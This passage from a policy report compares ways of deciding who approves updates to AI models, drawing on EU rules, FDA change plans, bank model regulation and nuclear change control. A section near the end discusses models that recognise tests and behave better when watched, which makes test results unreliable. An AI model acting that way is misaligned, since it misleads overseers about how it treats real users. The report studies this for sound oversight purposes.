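The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 address the separate question of when a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for it as a provider. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that cannot know or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models in the highest-risk class, that fixed threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

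A typical fine-tune falls far below this limit. Suppose an insurer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 5,000 letters, each about 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Three passes through the letters come to about 10⁷ tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. If the original model took 10²⁶ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than five million times the insurer's total. The insurer would not become the model's provider under this test, however much the fine-tune changed the model's behaviour.

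The guidelines treat the original developer differently. Any training it does after the first large training run counts as part of the same model's life. Retraining a default model therefore doesn't create a new model under EU law, and the Code's rules on changes determine whether the developer needs a new assessment.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with US federal agencies to test the capabilities of Astra, an upcoming model. The commitment covered only Astra and included no rule for later updates to it.

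### System prompts and the five sample updates

None of the rules above specifies who must approve an ordinary edit to a system prompt. The closest is a security control for High models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It requires a formal process to authorise, document, test and approve all modifications to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" before deployment. Changes to critical infrastructure need approval from more than one person, and OpenAI must keep records and be able to roll changes back.

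Read broadly, this control covers system prompts, since a prompt is part of an application. But it belongs to a list of defences against attackers and untrustworthy insiders. It doesn't mention prompts or require anyone to check how a change affects the model's answers, and it lets OpenAI choose the approver.

In October 2024 plans that it called non-binding, Anthropic described prompt edits as an emergency measure against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety limits. Engineers would normally patch the weakness, but if they could not do so immediately, Anthropic could adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety limits. Human reviewers would handle unusual cases and those that needed judgement, but Anthropic did not say there who would approve the new wording.

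A system prompt can therefore be one of a model's protections, and a line added in an emergency may still matter a year later. If a Safeguards Report relied on that line, deleting it could make the report out of date. An editor who didn't know what the line was for would have no reason to ask for a review.

If the imaginary company followed OpenAI's frameworks, the tone edit would need no senior review. The stricter filter against fraudulent emails wouldn't either, provided it didn't weaken protection against something worse. The requirements for the insurer's fine-tune would depend on the underlying model's rating and on whether an existing report covered the result. Permission to send email might count as a significant new feature or a connection that materially increases risk.

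The retrained default model is the most likely of the five to need review. Under the Preparedness Framework, the update would go to the chief executive only if it might reach a threshold that no existing report addressed, no matter how many people used it. In a multi-project programme, a change that affected every project would go to the executives whether or not it was dangerous.

The table sets out what each rule covers. A company may have private rules for the changes in the last column.

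| Rule | What triggers a new review or report | Who decides | What the rule leaves to teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that no existing report addresses | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Tone edits, most filter changes and most fine-tunes of models below High |
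| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks; a check every six months | OpenAI, with oversight for EU purposes by the board of its Irish company | Changes that don't materially affect the risks |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Risk Reports on all deployed models, with updates on individual models between reports | Anthropic; the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review | Routine edits with no bearing on catastrophic risk |
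| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies | Updates that add little capability |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The developer, using its own published method | Modifications that the developer doesn't consider substantial |
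| EU Code of Practice | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Changes that leave that case intact, including most prompt edits |
| European Commission guidelines | A modification by another company that uses more than a third of the original training compute | The modifying company, which must work out whether it has become a provider | Almost all fine-tunes by customers |

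## The case for sorting updates by kind and reach

If an AI company copied the programme model, it would decide in advance which kinds of update a product team could approve and which needed executive approval. The main reason is that executives have little time and most updates don't need their judgement. IT departments, medical regulators and bank supervisors already sort technical changes in similar ways, although the regulators and supervisors combine their categories with tests or measurements.

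### Why most updates should stay with product teams

Suppose each of the imaginary company's three product teams makes ten updates a week. Executives would need ten hours to spend twenty minutes on each of the thirty. If only three affected the shared model or its permissions, executives could review just those, spend an hour on each, and still save seven hours.

The teams also know more about the other twenty-seven. The customer-service team reads the complaints and knows which replies customers find curt. An executive who had to approve a warmer tone would rely on the team's account of the problem, so this extra approval would add delay but little information.

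European bank supervisors have had too many changes to approve. Large banks use their own statistical models to work out how risky their loans are, and they need a supervisor's permission for important changes to those models. The European Central Bank carried out 74 on-site investigations of such models in 2025 (ECB, 2026). Banks' requests to use or change a model triggered more than 90% of them.

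The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, describes the consequences in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026). Supervisors had less capacity to investigate weaknesses on their own initiative, and banks had to wait to put improved models into use. Executives who had to approve every prompt edit could likewise delay repairs and have no time to look for unreported faults.

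A rule fixed beforehand is also quick to apply. A team can check in minutes whether an edit changes a file that other products use or adds a tool to the model's list. An auditor can check the same facts a year later without working out what the team expected at the time. Some AI developers have published rules that depend on whether a change is "material" or "meaningful", which are much harder to audit. Because the company sets the rule before anyone has a release to defend, a team in a hurry has less room to argue for a lower tier.

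### Routine and urgent changes in IT

ITIL, a widely used set of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three types. *Change Enablement*, a page on the IT service site of Metro State, an American university, describes them as they appear in ITIL 4.

A standard change is a low-risk, routine change that follows a documented procedure. Someone has already assessed and authorised the procedure, so staff can repeat it without asking again. *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, by the software company Atlassian, gives examples such as adding memory or replacing a failing router with an identical working one. It matters that the replacement is identical, because a different router might need new settings that nobody has assessed.

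A normal change has no advance approval. Staff schedule it and assess it in detail proportionate to its risk, and a "change authority" then decides whether to approve it. A change advisory board can give expert advice on high-impact changes. ITIL 4 encourages organisations to spread out approval authority, for instance by accepting a colleague's review or an automated test as approval.

An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, to resolve a major incident or install a critical security patch. Staff assess and authorise it faster than usual, leaving the paperwork and full review until afterwards. ITIL v5 Compass, an unofficial guide to the next version of ITIL, lists the same three types of change.

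An AI company could treat many prompt edits as standard changes, but it would have to approve a specific procedure, because a label such as "tone edit" is too vague. The procedure might let the team add up to two sentences about style, forbid deletions, and require the team to save the old text and run the usual tests.

### Medical devices that change under a plan

American law normally requires the maker of a medical device to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which makers may want to retrain many times. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and if it authorises both, the maker can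 make the planned changes without applying again.

The current advice on writing a plan is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a non-binding document from August 2025. The FDA's December 2024 version sets out three parts:

- **A description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also covers how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device.
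- **A modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, release the update and inform users.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol deals with the risks.

The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use.

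One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, meaning the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes, the maker updates the label, tells users and releases it.

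In a second version of the story, the retrained model can predict that a patient will become unstable. The maker wants to add this to the device's approved uses, but must submit a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

Another example shows why reach matters. A program analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors in primary care, and its plan allows the maker to extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard. The maker then wants to offer a version directly to patients, which would direct them to a dermatologist if a lesion looked dangerous. The maker would need a new application for this version even if the underlying analysis stayed the same, because patients using the program on their own face risks that the plan did not cover.

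A listed change also loses its advance approval if the maker departs from the protocol. In a third example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the maker must apply again. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same rule in the August 2025 guidance, which requires a new submission if a change is outside the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or pass marks.

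Makers have used such plans for real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The developers kept each patient's data within a single training or test set, and they checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

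Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) only partly support sorting by kind. The FDA decides in advance which kinds of change a maker may make alone, but each change must still pass its tests. Makers also have to predict what they will want to change, which may be one reason few use the plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI-enabled devices had no such plan.

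The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

### Numerical limits for banks' risk models

The EU's rules for banks add numbers to the categories. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted loans. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50%, for example, counts as €50. If a bank changes its model so that its loans look safer, it can hold less capital against the same loans.

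The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes to these models into three groups. It has lists of changes that always need approval or advance notice, and it also sets numerical limits:

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted loans that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Get the supervisor's approval first | 1.5% or more across the whole banking group, or 15% or more among the loans the model covers |
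| Notify the supervisor at least two months before | 5% or more among the loans the model covers |
| Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year | Any smaller fall, if the change is not on a list |

Suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted loans, and its mortgage model covers €30 billion of them. If a change to the model lowers the mortgage figure by €1.2 billion, or 4%, the bank can report it afterwards. If the change lowers the figure by €2.4 billion, which is 8% of the mortgage total and 1.2% of the group total, the bank must give two months' notice. If it lowers the figure by €3.3 billion, the bank needs approval, because although that is only 11% of the mortgage total, it is 1.65% of the group total. A moderate change to a widely used model can therefore need a higher level of review than a larger change to a minor one.

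The regulation also makes the limits harder to evade. A bank may not split one important change into several small ones, and if it is unsure which group a change belongs to, it must choose the strictest that might apply. The Commission used three groups partly so that supervisors could focus on the changes most likely to affect a bank's capital or the performance of its models.

In March 2026 the EBA proposed to redraw the groups after ten years of experience. Its draft keeps the limits in the table but shortens the list of changes that always need approval. For example, a bank would only have to give notice before changing how it assigns borrowers to its models, unless the effect exceeded a numerical limit. Fundamental changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, would still need approval. The draft needs the Commission's endorsement to become law, and the EU's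 legal database still listed the 2014 regulation as in force in July 2026.

The EBA considered relying on the numbers alone and decided against it. That would have exempted about 70% of the changes that needed approval over the previous three years, a reduction the EBA called "unwarranted". It was particularly concerned about changes to how a model ranks borrowers, because their effects may appear only at a different stage of the business cycle. A bank could test its new model on this year's loans, find almost no difference, and still have a model that fails in a recession.

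A good reason to sort updates partly by kind is that tests measure a change under the conditions the testers chose, and some kinds of change are known to cause trouble under other conditions. An AI model given permission to send email might behave perfectly in a week of tests and then be misused by a fraudster.

The supervisors also have an option between approving a change and refusing it. The ECB announced that from 1 October 2026 it would let banks make most of the important changes soon after submitting a complete application, provided their internal control staff confirmed that the new model followed the rules. Until the ECB has investigated on site, the bank must keep its risk weights at no less than 98% of their previous level. The bank can therefore use its improved model quickly, but it gains little if the model mistakenly makes its loans look too safe.

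### A scheme for AI updates

The scheme below is this report's own. It applies the programme rule to AI updates, with details taken from the rules for IT, medical devices and banks.

The head of a product can approve an update if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It reaches only that product.
- The team can undo it, along with most of its consequences.
- It leaves the model's permissions alone.

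Executives must approve an update if any of these is true:

- It reaches a model, filter or prompt that several products share.
- It gives the model a new ability.
- It weakens a safeguard.

Anything that fits neither list goes to the executives, and so do doubtful cases. An example is a change inside one product that permanently deletes customers' stored conversations.

The rule on safeguards treats tightening and loosening differently, as does part of the EBA's draft. Under that draft, a bank would have to give two months' notice before removing a test of its models or lowering a pass mark, but could normally report stricter tests after introducing them. Similarly, the head of an AI product could approve tightening its filter but not loosening it.

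| Sample update | Who approves it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone edit to one product's system prompt | Head of the customer-service product | One product, and the team can restore the old wording at once |
| Stricter filter against fraudulent emails | Head of the product if only one uses the filter; executives if all three share it | It strengthens a safeguard, but a shared filter can block other teams' customers |
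| Fine-tune for one insurer | Head of the customer-service product, if the safeguards stay as strong | One customer has a separate version and can return to the original |
| Retrained default model | Executives | It changes the answers in all three products |
| Permission to send email | Executives | It adds an ability, and nobody can unsend the emails |

The tone edit is the simplest. The head of customer service could approve a procedure for such edits once and let the team follow it, as with a standard change in IT. The team would still have to check that each edit added a sentence and didn't replace one that protected users.

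The filter is harder to place because the update makes the product safer in one respect. Suppose a bank uses the customer-service product to write genuine warnings to its account holders. A filter that blocks emails imitating a bank might block these too. If the chat assistant's team could tighten a shared filter on its own, another team would have to handle the bank's complaints. To avoid delays, the executives could agree in advance that the safety team may tighten shared filters within set limits and report the changes afterwards.

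The head of the product should decide on the insurer's fine-tune only if it leaves the model's refusals intact. Executives could settle this with a plan like those for medical devices. The plan might allow any fine-tune that uses a customer's own business documents, runs behind the normal filters, serves only that customer, and passes fixed tests of accuracy and refusals. The insurer's letters would probably qualify, but a collection of conversations in which a model answered dangerous questions would not. OpenAI also approves a class of updates at once by exempting fine-tunes of its less capable models, though it bases the exemption on the original model's capabilities.

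The retrained model would go to the executives every time. They could require the head of each product to confirm that the product's prompts still work, much as Crossrail eventually required every affected part of the programme to approve a change.

The scheme doesn't rely on reach alone. Giving a model permission to send email, for example, affects only one product, but a user may have to live with the result of a message the model sends to their employer.

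Teams will sometimes sort an update wrongly, whether by mistake or to avoid a delay. The UK government recommends keeping the register of changes open to the core team, so that people can see whether a proposal affects their own work. An engineer on the programming tool might notice that her product also uses a prompt listed as "customer-service". The EBA's draft would require a bank's independent reviewers to check how the bank had categorised each change. An AI company could have someone outside the product teams do the same for a sample of updates.

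### Whether kind and reach predict effect

The main objection to the scheme is that an update's category may be a poor guide to its effects. A team knows which file it changed and which products use that file, but users care about how the model behaves. The line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt would have met all three conditions for local approval, yet Anthropic had to remove it after broader tests. Without those tests, executives might not have caught the problem either.

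Narrow, routine or planned updates can also have unexpected effects. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its answers on unrelated ones. In 2024, a routine type of update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. In the FDA's patient monitor example, the maker carries out the kind of retraining it had planned, but the retraining produces an ability the maker had not expected.

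The bank figures can support either side. If relying on numbers alone would have removed about 70% of the changes that needed approval, then most of those changes needed it because of their kind, and their measured effect was below the limits. A critic could conclude that the categories wasted supervisors' time. The EBA partly agreed, since it shortened the list, but it also thought some of these changes were dangerous in ways that the measurements did not capture. The figures cannot show how often each side was right, because they cover only the effect on capital when the bank made the change and not the model's later performance.

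Defenders of the scheme can reply that a company could redraw its categories after each incident. After the problem with Claude Code, for instance, a company might decide that any prompt edit limiting the length of answers in a programming tool needs wider tests and a second approver. The UK government's guidance likewise recommends keeping the system of change control under continuous review. Each correction would make the rule a better guide to an update's effects, and teams would still know where to send an update before they started work.

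The EU's experience gives this reply only modest support. The EU took ten years to propose a major revision of its rules, and it did so mainly because too many changes needed approval, not because a small change had caused a disaster. An AI company could revise its own rules in a week, but it would first have to notice the harm and trace it to a particular update, which is difficult when several teams change the same model in the same month.

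Redrawing the categories can also bring back the problem the scheme is meant to solve. If every incident adds another kind of update to the executives' list and nothing ever comes off it, they will eventually have as little time as the bank supervisors did. The company would need to return some kinds of update to the teams after a long run without trouble. Even then, it would learn only after harm had happened. That may be acceptable when the harm is a few weeks of curt replies, but not when the first mistake sends thousands of customers' private documents to strangers.

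## The case for sorting updates by tested effect

A company can find some harmful updates before release by testing every update and using the results to decide who approves it. The approval tiers stay the same, but an update goes to executives when tests show that the model's behaviour has moved past a set limit, whichever file an engineer edited. If Anthropic had run its broader tests on every prompt edit, it could have caught the Claude Code problem before release.

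The closest working model is a rule that American nuclear plants have used, in various forms, for more than fifty years.

### How nuclear plants decide what needs approval

Each American plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the calculations showing that it could cope with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plant partly on the strength of this report. Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, the operator may then change the plant or its procedures without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets one of eight criteria. The criteria, as set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online copy of the rule, cover any change that would:

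- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the method of calculation that the safety report relies on

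The operator's own staff apply the rule. They first check whether the change affects the technical specifications or falls under some other regulation. They then check whether it could harm the way any part of the plant is designed to work. If it could, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. If the change meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making it.

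The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) gives the example of a plant that wanted to install a flood outlet device. Staff screened the change because the device could affect equipment for shutting down the reactor safely. They concluded that it needed no full evaluation, and NRC inspectors later agreed.

For most changes, the review ends at this stage. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carried out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year, and that the criteria alone led to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. At a site with one reactor, that would be one amendment for roughly 4,750 screenings.

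Operators must keep a written evaluation explaining why a change needed no amendment. They keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months they send the NRC a summary of the changes.

Operators mostly have to calculate these effects, because they can't cause an accident in a working reactor to measure them. Finding an update's effects is easier for AI developers, who can put thousands of questions to a new version before any customer uses it.

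### Disputes over the nuclear rule

The words "more than minimal" have been hard to interpret for years. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 96-07, Revision 1* (2000), the industry's guidance on the rule, the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999 because it and the industry had interpreted the requirements differently. The rewrite didn't end the confusion. The inspector general's auditors met an inspector with more than ten years' experience who had looked up the phrase's meaning in the original rulemaking documents.

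NRC staff proposed treating an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. An advisory committee told the NRC that this figure was not sufficiently justified and asked for a fuller explanation of how to manage a series of small increases.

Suppose an accident would release a radiation dose of 15 units and the limit is 25. The gap is 10, so under the 10% rule one change may add 1 unit. The gap is now 9, so the next change may add 0.9. After seven such changes the gap is 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8, and the operator has used more than half the original margin without asking anyone. A separate guideline value for the accident could stop the series sooner, but the 10% rule alone would not.

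The best-known dispute concerns the San Onofre plant in California. Its operator, Southern California Edison, replaced the steam generators in two reactors in 2010 and 2011 without seeking an amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in both reactors' generators. Edison closed the reactors permanently in 2013. The NRC later blamed the wear on vibration caused by changes to the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

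NRC inspectors had accepted Edison's paperwork in 2009 after looking at it as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. Specialists who reviewed it after the shutdown found conclusions that lacked enough support. The NRC (2016) reports that Edison had also failed to identify at least 14 changes to its calculation methods that needed evaluation.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right. A former senior official in the NRC's regional office said that Edison should have asked for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Other officials thought, based on what the NRC had reviewed, that Edison hadn't needed an amendment. Of the 53 plants that had replaced steam generators under the rule since 1989, only six had obtained an amendment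 first.

San Onofre's baseline was also out of date. Regional staff found that the safety report omitted many changes Edison had made to the steam generators over 25 years. The NRC was supposed to review updates to the report. Edison submitted six, but the NRC documented only two reviews in ten years.

An AI company could make the same mistakes by leaving a change out of the tests, or by comparing the updated model with a version that no longer matches the product. It could also change the tests themselves. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that an operator had to analyse the plant before and after a change by the same method, and could not justify the change by comparing results from two different methods of calculation. Likewise, an AI company that rewrites its honesty test has to run the new test on the old model too.

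NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes letting operators rely more on numerical risk estimates. They could use the estimated frequency of core damage, and of a large early release of radioactive material, to show that an increase in accident or malfunction risk is no more than minimal. They would still have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. Operators could also adopt new calculation methods without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported the proposal around the start of July 2026, when it was issued. It had apparently not become final by late October, since gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, described a different rule as the first major reactor change that the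 NRC had finalised under the same presidential order.

### A version for AI updates

Researchers have proposed parts of a similar system for AI. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of tests whenever a company changes the model, its prompts or its document retrieval, or makes a major update to the documents. The set would include earlier failures, so that an old fault could not return unnoticed. This report proposes the scheme below, which adds approval tiers.

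A separate team runs the same tests on every update, using the whole product with its prompt, filters and tools. If every result stays within its limit, the head of the product can approve the update. If several products use the changed part, the head of the shared-model team makes that decision instead. If any result exceeds its limit, the update goes to the executives. All the limits are invented.

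| Test | What it measures | Largest shift that a team or product head may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Share of difficult tasks solved | 2 percentage points either way |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Share of dangerous requests refused | A fall of 1 point |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of ordinary requests wrongly refused | A rise of 1 point |
| Honesty | Share of replies that correct a user's false belief | A fall of 2 points |
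| Tone | Average warmth on a ten-point scale | 1 point either way |

Both drops and gains in capability need limits, because a less capable model serves its users worse, while a much more capable one may be able to do new kinds of harm. Refusals need two tests, one on dangerous requests and one on harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

The company compares each update with both the last release and the last version that executives approved. If it compared updates only with the last release, four in a row could each reduce honesty by 1.5 points and stay within the limit, for a total fall of 6 points. Because the company also compares them with the approved version, the second of these updates would go to the executives, as honesty would have fallen by 3 points.

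In the table below, an earlier retraining has raised capability by 1.5 points since the executives last approved a version. The other scores are the same in both comparisons. All three products share the filter.

| Sample update | Invented shift from the last release | Capability against the last approved version | Approver by test results | Approver by kind and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone edit | Honesty −3, tone +0.8 | +1.5 | Executives | Head of the customer-service product |
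| Stricter filter | Harmful requests refused +2, harmless requests refused +0.3 | +1.5 | Head of the shared-model team | Executives |
| Insurer's fine-tune | Capability −1, tone −0.5 | +0.5 | Head of the customer-service product | Head of the customer-service product |
| Retrained default model | Capability +1.5 | +3 | Executives | Executives |
| Permission to send email | None | +1.5 | Head of the chat assistant | Executives |

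Three of the five updates change tier. The tone edit moves up because the warmer model agrees with more customers who are wrong about their policies. The filter moves down because it blocks few legitimate requests. Both moves make sense if the tests are good. A company that sorted updates by kind could have missed that the tone edit made the model less honest.

The email permission also moves to a lower approval tier, which is much harder to defend. The permission doesn't affect the scores because the tests measure what the model writes, and none of them gives the model an email account. The retrained model stays with the executives only because it is compared with the last approved version.

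### Setting limits that mean something

An update can raise a model's average score and still make it worse for some users. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new model may have gained 60 correct answers and lost 40 that people relied on.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied losses of this kind in small models that anyone can download. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. After one update, a model's answer to a quiz question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, the expected answer, to the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also looked for an easily computed warning sign, such as the model's confidence in its answer, but none worked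 best for every task and update. A company would therefore do better to compare the old and new versions' answers and limit how many correct ones it is willing to lose.

Tests of this kind can find problems in routine updates. In a preliminary trial, *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, flagged 16 regressions across three successive updates, 11 of them serious enough to block release. Only one of the 16 came from storing the model's weights less precisely, and the rest came from retraining the model and training a smaller copy of it. The result supports testing, but it also suggests that the kind of update helps predict its risk.

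Chance can push a score past a limit even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model scores 90% for honesty and the company asks 1,000 new questions each time. The standard error of the difference between two runs is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If two versions were identical, the second would score more than 2 points lower about 7% of the time. With thirty updates a week, the executives would receive about two false alarms a week from this test alone. Asking 10,000 questions each time would eliminate almost all of them.

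A bad update can also pass by chance. An update that really lowers honesty by 2.5 points has about a 36% chance of staying within the limit on a 1,000-question test. If a team ran the test three times and reported only the best result, the update would pass about 74% of the time. The testing team should therefore record every run and decide in advance how many will count.

Chishti and Oyinloye tried 25 prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each, and found that a model's answers to the same prompt sometimes passed every check in one run and failed in another. They set the limits for these checks by intuition. They leave open how to set better limits and how many runs are enough, which are practical problems for anyone who tests language models.

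### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

For rare but serious failures, such as revealing another customer's documents, the company would want to see no failures at all. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

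(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that would be up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the company would need 3 million clean tests.

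The same 3,000 tests would be far more reassuring for a product with 2,000 conversations a day, because the bound would be two failures a day. Tests estimate the failure rate, but the number of people affected also depends on the product's reach. A company that sorts updates by tested effect therefore still needs to know their reach, and should require more tests or set tighter limits for widely used products.

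The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of the same request count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

### Harms that nobody thought to measure

A test suite covers only what people thought to test. OpenAI, for example, had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives another example. Programmers often put small tests inside their Python code. When working on a file, Claude Haiku 3 kept all of these tests, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A company that checked only whether the finished code ran might have missed these changes.

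Supporters of testing can reply that each failure leads to a new test, so the suite improves. But the new test only helps if the same failure happens again. Redrawing categories after each incident had the same weakness.

The nuclear rule offers a better answer, because two of its criteria cover changes that could make possible a type of accident, or a result of a malfunction, that nobody has evaluated. An AI company could add a similar question to its form about whether the update could cause a kind of harm that none of the tests covers. The email permission would then go to the executives whatever its scores. But someone has to answer the question by judgement, which brings back part of the sorting by kind that the tests were meant to replace.

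### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and if a model behaves better when it does, its results don't apply to ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 80% of the 3,000 tests and never misbehaves in those. Only the other 600 tests then provide evidence about how it treats real users. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3/600, or 1 in 200, which would allow up to 50,000 failures a day at 10 million conversations. In practice the company wouldn't know the 80% figure, so it couldn't confidently correct for it.

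A model's ability to recognise tests matters particularly when test scores determine who approves an update. Retraining might make the model better at spotting tests without making it any safer. Its measured failure rate would then fall, and the update would stay with a lower tier when executives ought to see it.

The company can make its tests harder to recognise by drawing them from records of real use, as OpenAI does when it replays past work in Codex. It can also look for remarks about being tested in the model's answers and written reasoning, and escalate any update that makes such remarks more common. Neither method is complete, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Clean results should count for less when a model often shows signs of recognising tests, and an update to such a model should not move to a lower tier on its scores alone.

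### The cost of testing everything

If the imaginary company makes thirty updates a week and runs five tests of 10,000 questions on each, it has to grade 1.5 million answers a week. Software can grade most of them, but if people check 1% and spend a minute on each answer, the checking takes 250 hours a week. Sorting by kind, in contrast, took almost no time and saved the executives seven hours.

Developers could run a shorter test on every update and the full set only if any result changes, much as the nuclear industry screens changes before evaluating them. But short tests miss small changes. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in the honesty example is about 1.9 points, so a real fall of 2 points would often look like chance. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce this error, but a team that saw the questions repeatedly could start to write prompts to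 suit those questions.

The company could reduce testing further by testing a fixed procedure once, such as adding up to two sentences about style, and then testing only a sample of the edits made under it. That would be reasonable for a product with a few thousand users. But the company would again be relying on an edit's category instead of its tested effect, and the tone edit in the table is the kind of update that would be approved without a test.

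## The case for tests, staged release and rollback in place of sign-off

Whether updates are sorted by kind or by tested effect, some go to executives for approval. Many software engineers would send executives few or none, and would rely instead on peer review, automated tests, staged release and rollback.

Critics of sign-off argue that people far from the work can't tell good changes from bad ones. *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the research behind this view, asks how an outside board could read tens of thousands of lines of code by hundreds of engineers and predict the effect on a complex system. Waiting for the board also does harm, because updates pile up between meetings. Crossrail's change committee met every two weeks. On that schedule, the imaginary AI company's three product teams would bring sixty updates to each meeting, and releasing them all together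 would make it much harder to find the one that broke something.

### What the surveys found

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google Cloud. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for both jobs.

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) report on surveys from 2014 to 2017, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They invited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Respondents described their team's practices and performance, including how often the team released software, how long finished code took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes failed.

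The surveys distinguished four ways of approving changes. *Management Practices for Software* lists the result for each:

| How the organisation approved changes | Link with performance |
|---|---|
| An outside board or manager approved every change | Lower performance |
| Only high-risk changes needed approval | No significant link |
| Colleagues reviewed each other's changes | Higher performance |
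| No approval process | Higher performance |

Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to get code to users and to restore service. The share of their changes that failed was no different. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

That conclusion applies to organisations that send every change to a board. Tiered approval is closer to the approach in the second row of the table, for which the surveys found neither benefit nor harm.

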